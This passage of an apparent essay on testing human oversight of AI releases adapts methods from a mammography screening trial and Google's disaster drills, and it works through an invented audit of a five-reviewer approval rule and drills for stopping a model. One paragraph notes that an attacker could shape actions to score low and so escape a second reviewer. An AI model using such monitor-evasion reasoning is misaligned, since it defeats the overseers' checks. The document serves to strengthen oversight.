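| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the new system cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. It also emphasises a 12% lower number of interval cancers, 82 against 93, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. The improvement in the share of cancers caught is less likely to be due to chance.

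The trial changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's markings and how much harm, if any, came from dropping the second reader. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, an AI program and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the program alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results met that trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

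Much of the method carries over to AI oversight. A company can randomly assign each agent session to one monitor or two, decide beforehand how much worse the simpler system may be, count both kinds of error, and look back months later for harm that nobody noticed at the time. It can also copy the idea of using a second reviewer only for risky cases.

MASAI's result doesn't carry over to AI oversight, because tumours don't try to avoid detection. An attacker who learned that low-scoring actions get only one reviewer would try to make an attack score low. MASAI also had tens of thousands of cases and a fairly reliable way to learn the truth about them within two years, and release decisions have neither. Accepting up to 20% more missed cases might be reasonable for an agent's reversible actions but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

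A comparison can also go out of date. MASAI used one version of one AI program. When researchers in Norway ran a newer version of that program on old scans, it gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1% with the older version. This change was an improvement, but the next version of an AI monitor could just as well be worse at the task a company relies on it for.

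The easiest way to compare arrangements for release decisions is to recount old votes. With each reviewer's verdict on every planted case, the tester can work out what any smaller group or different voting rule would have decided. But this assumes that people would have voted the same way in a smaller group. Research on bystanders suggests that a reviewer who knows nobody else will check may look harder. So for some planted cases, the tester should tell one reviewer, truthfully, that the decision is theirs alone.

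### Timed drills

Planted cases test judgement, but an arrangement can also fail because nobody can reach the right person. Google looks for such failures in a yearly exercise, lasting several days, in which staff deliberately break working systems and keep important people from taking part. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's California headquarters.

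An approval-tracking computer system switched over to a backup successfully, but it was useless because everyone who could give the important approvals was at headquarters and therefore unreachable. Only those same people could change who the approvers were.

The company also had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and the company discovered that the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the whole group on hold, with music playing.

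In a different test, a data centre needed generator fuel during a long power cut. Staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

Reading the plans would have exposed few of these faults. But some of the exercises have caused real outages and lost revenue, and Google has a central team ready to reverse any test that goes wrong.

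A drill for AI oversight could involve stopping a copy of the system or a small share of its traffic. The tester should measure the time from the first alarm until the system has actually stopped, because the command can fail after the overseers decide to stop it. The tester should also choose at random which overseers are unavailable and hold some drills at night. A night drill would test the assumption that overseers' delays are unrelated, which was used to calculate that the first of five overseers answers in 12 minutes on average.

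In other drills, the overseers should disagree. One reports that the model is attacking real computers, while another insists that the activity is a harmless test. If the rule lets any one overseer order a stop, staff should stop the system despite the disagreement. The drill shows whether they do so or wait to discuss it first.

### Symptoms worth checking

Full tests take time, so it helps to know where to look first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching for whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less and less, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The table adds signs that follow from the failures described in earlier sections.

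| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers never disagree | They see each other's verdicts first, rely on the same evidence or approve everything | Collect sealed verdicts on planted cases and count shared misses |
| Reviews finish too fast | Tired reviewers, too many items, or too much trust in automatic checks | Compare review times for planted cases that reviewers caught and missed |
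| Objections have no owner | The problem falls between two parties' duties, or the named person has left | Trace the last ten objections to a named person and a written answer |
| One party supplies all the evidence | The others lack access, time or money to run their own tests | Trace each verdict to its raw data, then plant an error in that party's data |
| Stops wait for a meeting | An unclear rule, or fear of blame for a false alarm | Order an unannounced stop while two overseers disagree |

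None of these symptoms proves that anything is wrong. Reviewers may agree because the cases are easy, or work fast because they are experts. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people learn to satisfy them. If a company sets a minimum review time, some reviewers will just leave the page open longer.

Sending reviewers fewer items may prevent hasty reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as they receive more decisions about an AI agent, and finds that referring more decisions to them can be less safe. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, but it is consistent with the behavior of Claude Code's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

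### An audit of the five reviewers

The numbers in this example audit are invented. The company has used its 4-of-5 rule for a year, for new models and smaller updates. An auditor who works for none of the five hid 40 dangerous versions among 200 real updates that turned out to be safe. The auditor also asked what evidence each reviewer had relied on.

| Reviewer | Dangerous versions approved (of 40) | Safe updates refused (of 200) | Evidence |
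|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 6 | 10 | Its own tests |
| Board committee | The same 6 | The same 10 | The safety team's reports |
| Second outside evaluator | The same 6 and 2 more | The same 10 and 6 more | The safety team's test records |
| First outside evaluator | 8 | 16 | Its own tests |
| Government institute | 6 | 12 | Its own classified tests |

The five voters had only three separate sources of evidence. The second evaluator was supposed to run its own tests but had fallen behind and begun rereading the safety team's results instead. Whenever the safety team made a mistake, three votes were wrong, and the decision needed only one more vote.

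The first evaluator or the institute supplied that vote in four of the six cases. The group approved 4 of the 40 dangerous versions, or 10%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 21%. If the reviewers had made the same number of mistakes independently, they would have approved about 0.35%. The formula for the effective number of overseers gives about 1.9 for these five. The group would probably approve more than 10% under normal conditions, because one version in six was dangerous in this test, which gave the reviewers more practice at finding danger than they would normally get.

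The auditor then recounted the votes under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Dangerous versions approved (of 40) | Safe updates blocked (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team alone | 6 | 10 |
| Current rule, 4 of 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Unanimity, 5 of 5 | 1 | 37 |
| No vote for the board, 3 of 4 | 4 | 14 |
| No vote for the board, 3 of 4, and the second evaluator runs its own tests (estimate) | About 2 | About 7 |

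Taking away the board's vote changes nothing, because the board always voted the same way as the safety team. The auditor estimated that restoring the second evaluator's independence cuts both wrong approvals and wrong blocks by about half. This assumes that the evaluator would still approve 20% of dangerous versions and refuse 8% of safe ones, but that its mistakes would no longer be the same as the safety team's. The other three voters all approved one dangerous version, and exactly two of them approved another four, so the expected number of wrong approvals is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. Among safe versions, at least two of the three refused 5 and exactly one refused 28, so the expected number of wrong blocks is 5 + 28 × 0.08, or about 7.

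Three unannounced drills on a copy of the service followed. Under the incident plan, a deputy takes over if the head of the safety team doesn't respond within 15 minutes.

| Drill | Time to stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday, everyone available | 6 minutes | The head of the safety team stopped the model |
| Sunday night, head unavailable | 70 minutes | The deputy's permission to stop the model had expired |
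| First evaluator reports danger, safety team disagrees | 55 minutes | Staff called a meeting, although the evaluator could have ordered the stop alone |

Finally, the auditor checked what had happened to the year's 22 objections. The head of the safety team was the named owner of all of them and had answered 17 in writing. The other five were about how the model behaved when customers connected it to other companies' software. The head had passed these to the product team, which thought the safety team was handling them.

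The company should not add a party. A sixth reviewer who also relied on the safety team's results would leave both error counts unchanged, even if the rule rose to 5 of 6. A sixth reviewer with its own tests might help, but the company already has an evaluator that could do this work given enough time and money.

It should remove the board's vote and require three approvals from the remaining four reviewers. A release would still need approval from at least two of the three outside reviewers, as it does now.

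The full group caught only two more dangerous versions than the safety team did alone, which could be chance, and it blocked four more safe updates. These results aren't enough to justify returning approval to the safety team, because the auditor tested an honest team. Planted cases can't show what that team would do if the company's leaders pressed it to approve a dangerous model, and that risk is a large part of the reason for having outsiders vote. Giving the safety team sole approval would be reasonable if the decisions were only about routine, reversible updates.

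Stopping the model does need one accountable overseer. The company should always have a single officer on duty whose job is to stop the model, without holding a meeting, when any reviewer orders it or when harm may be continuing. The reviewers should still be able to trigger a stop directly. The head of the safety team should also take back the five unanswered objections, because no one was responsible for them after they were passed to another team.

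The improvement in the release decision is still an estimate. Once the second evaluator is running its own tests, the auditor should plant another 40 cases, of different kinds, and repeat the two drills that went badly.
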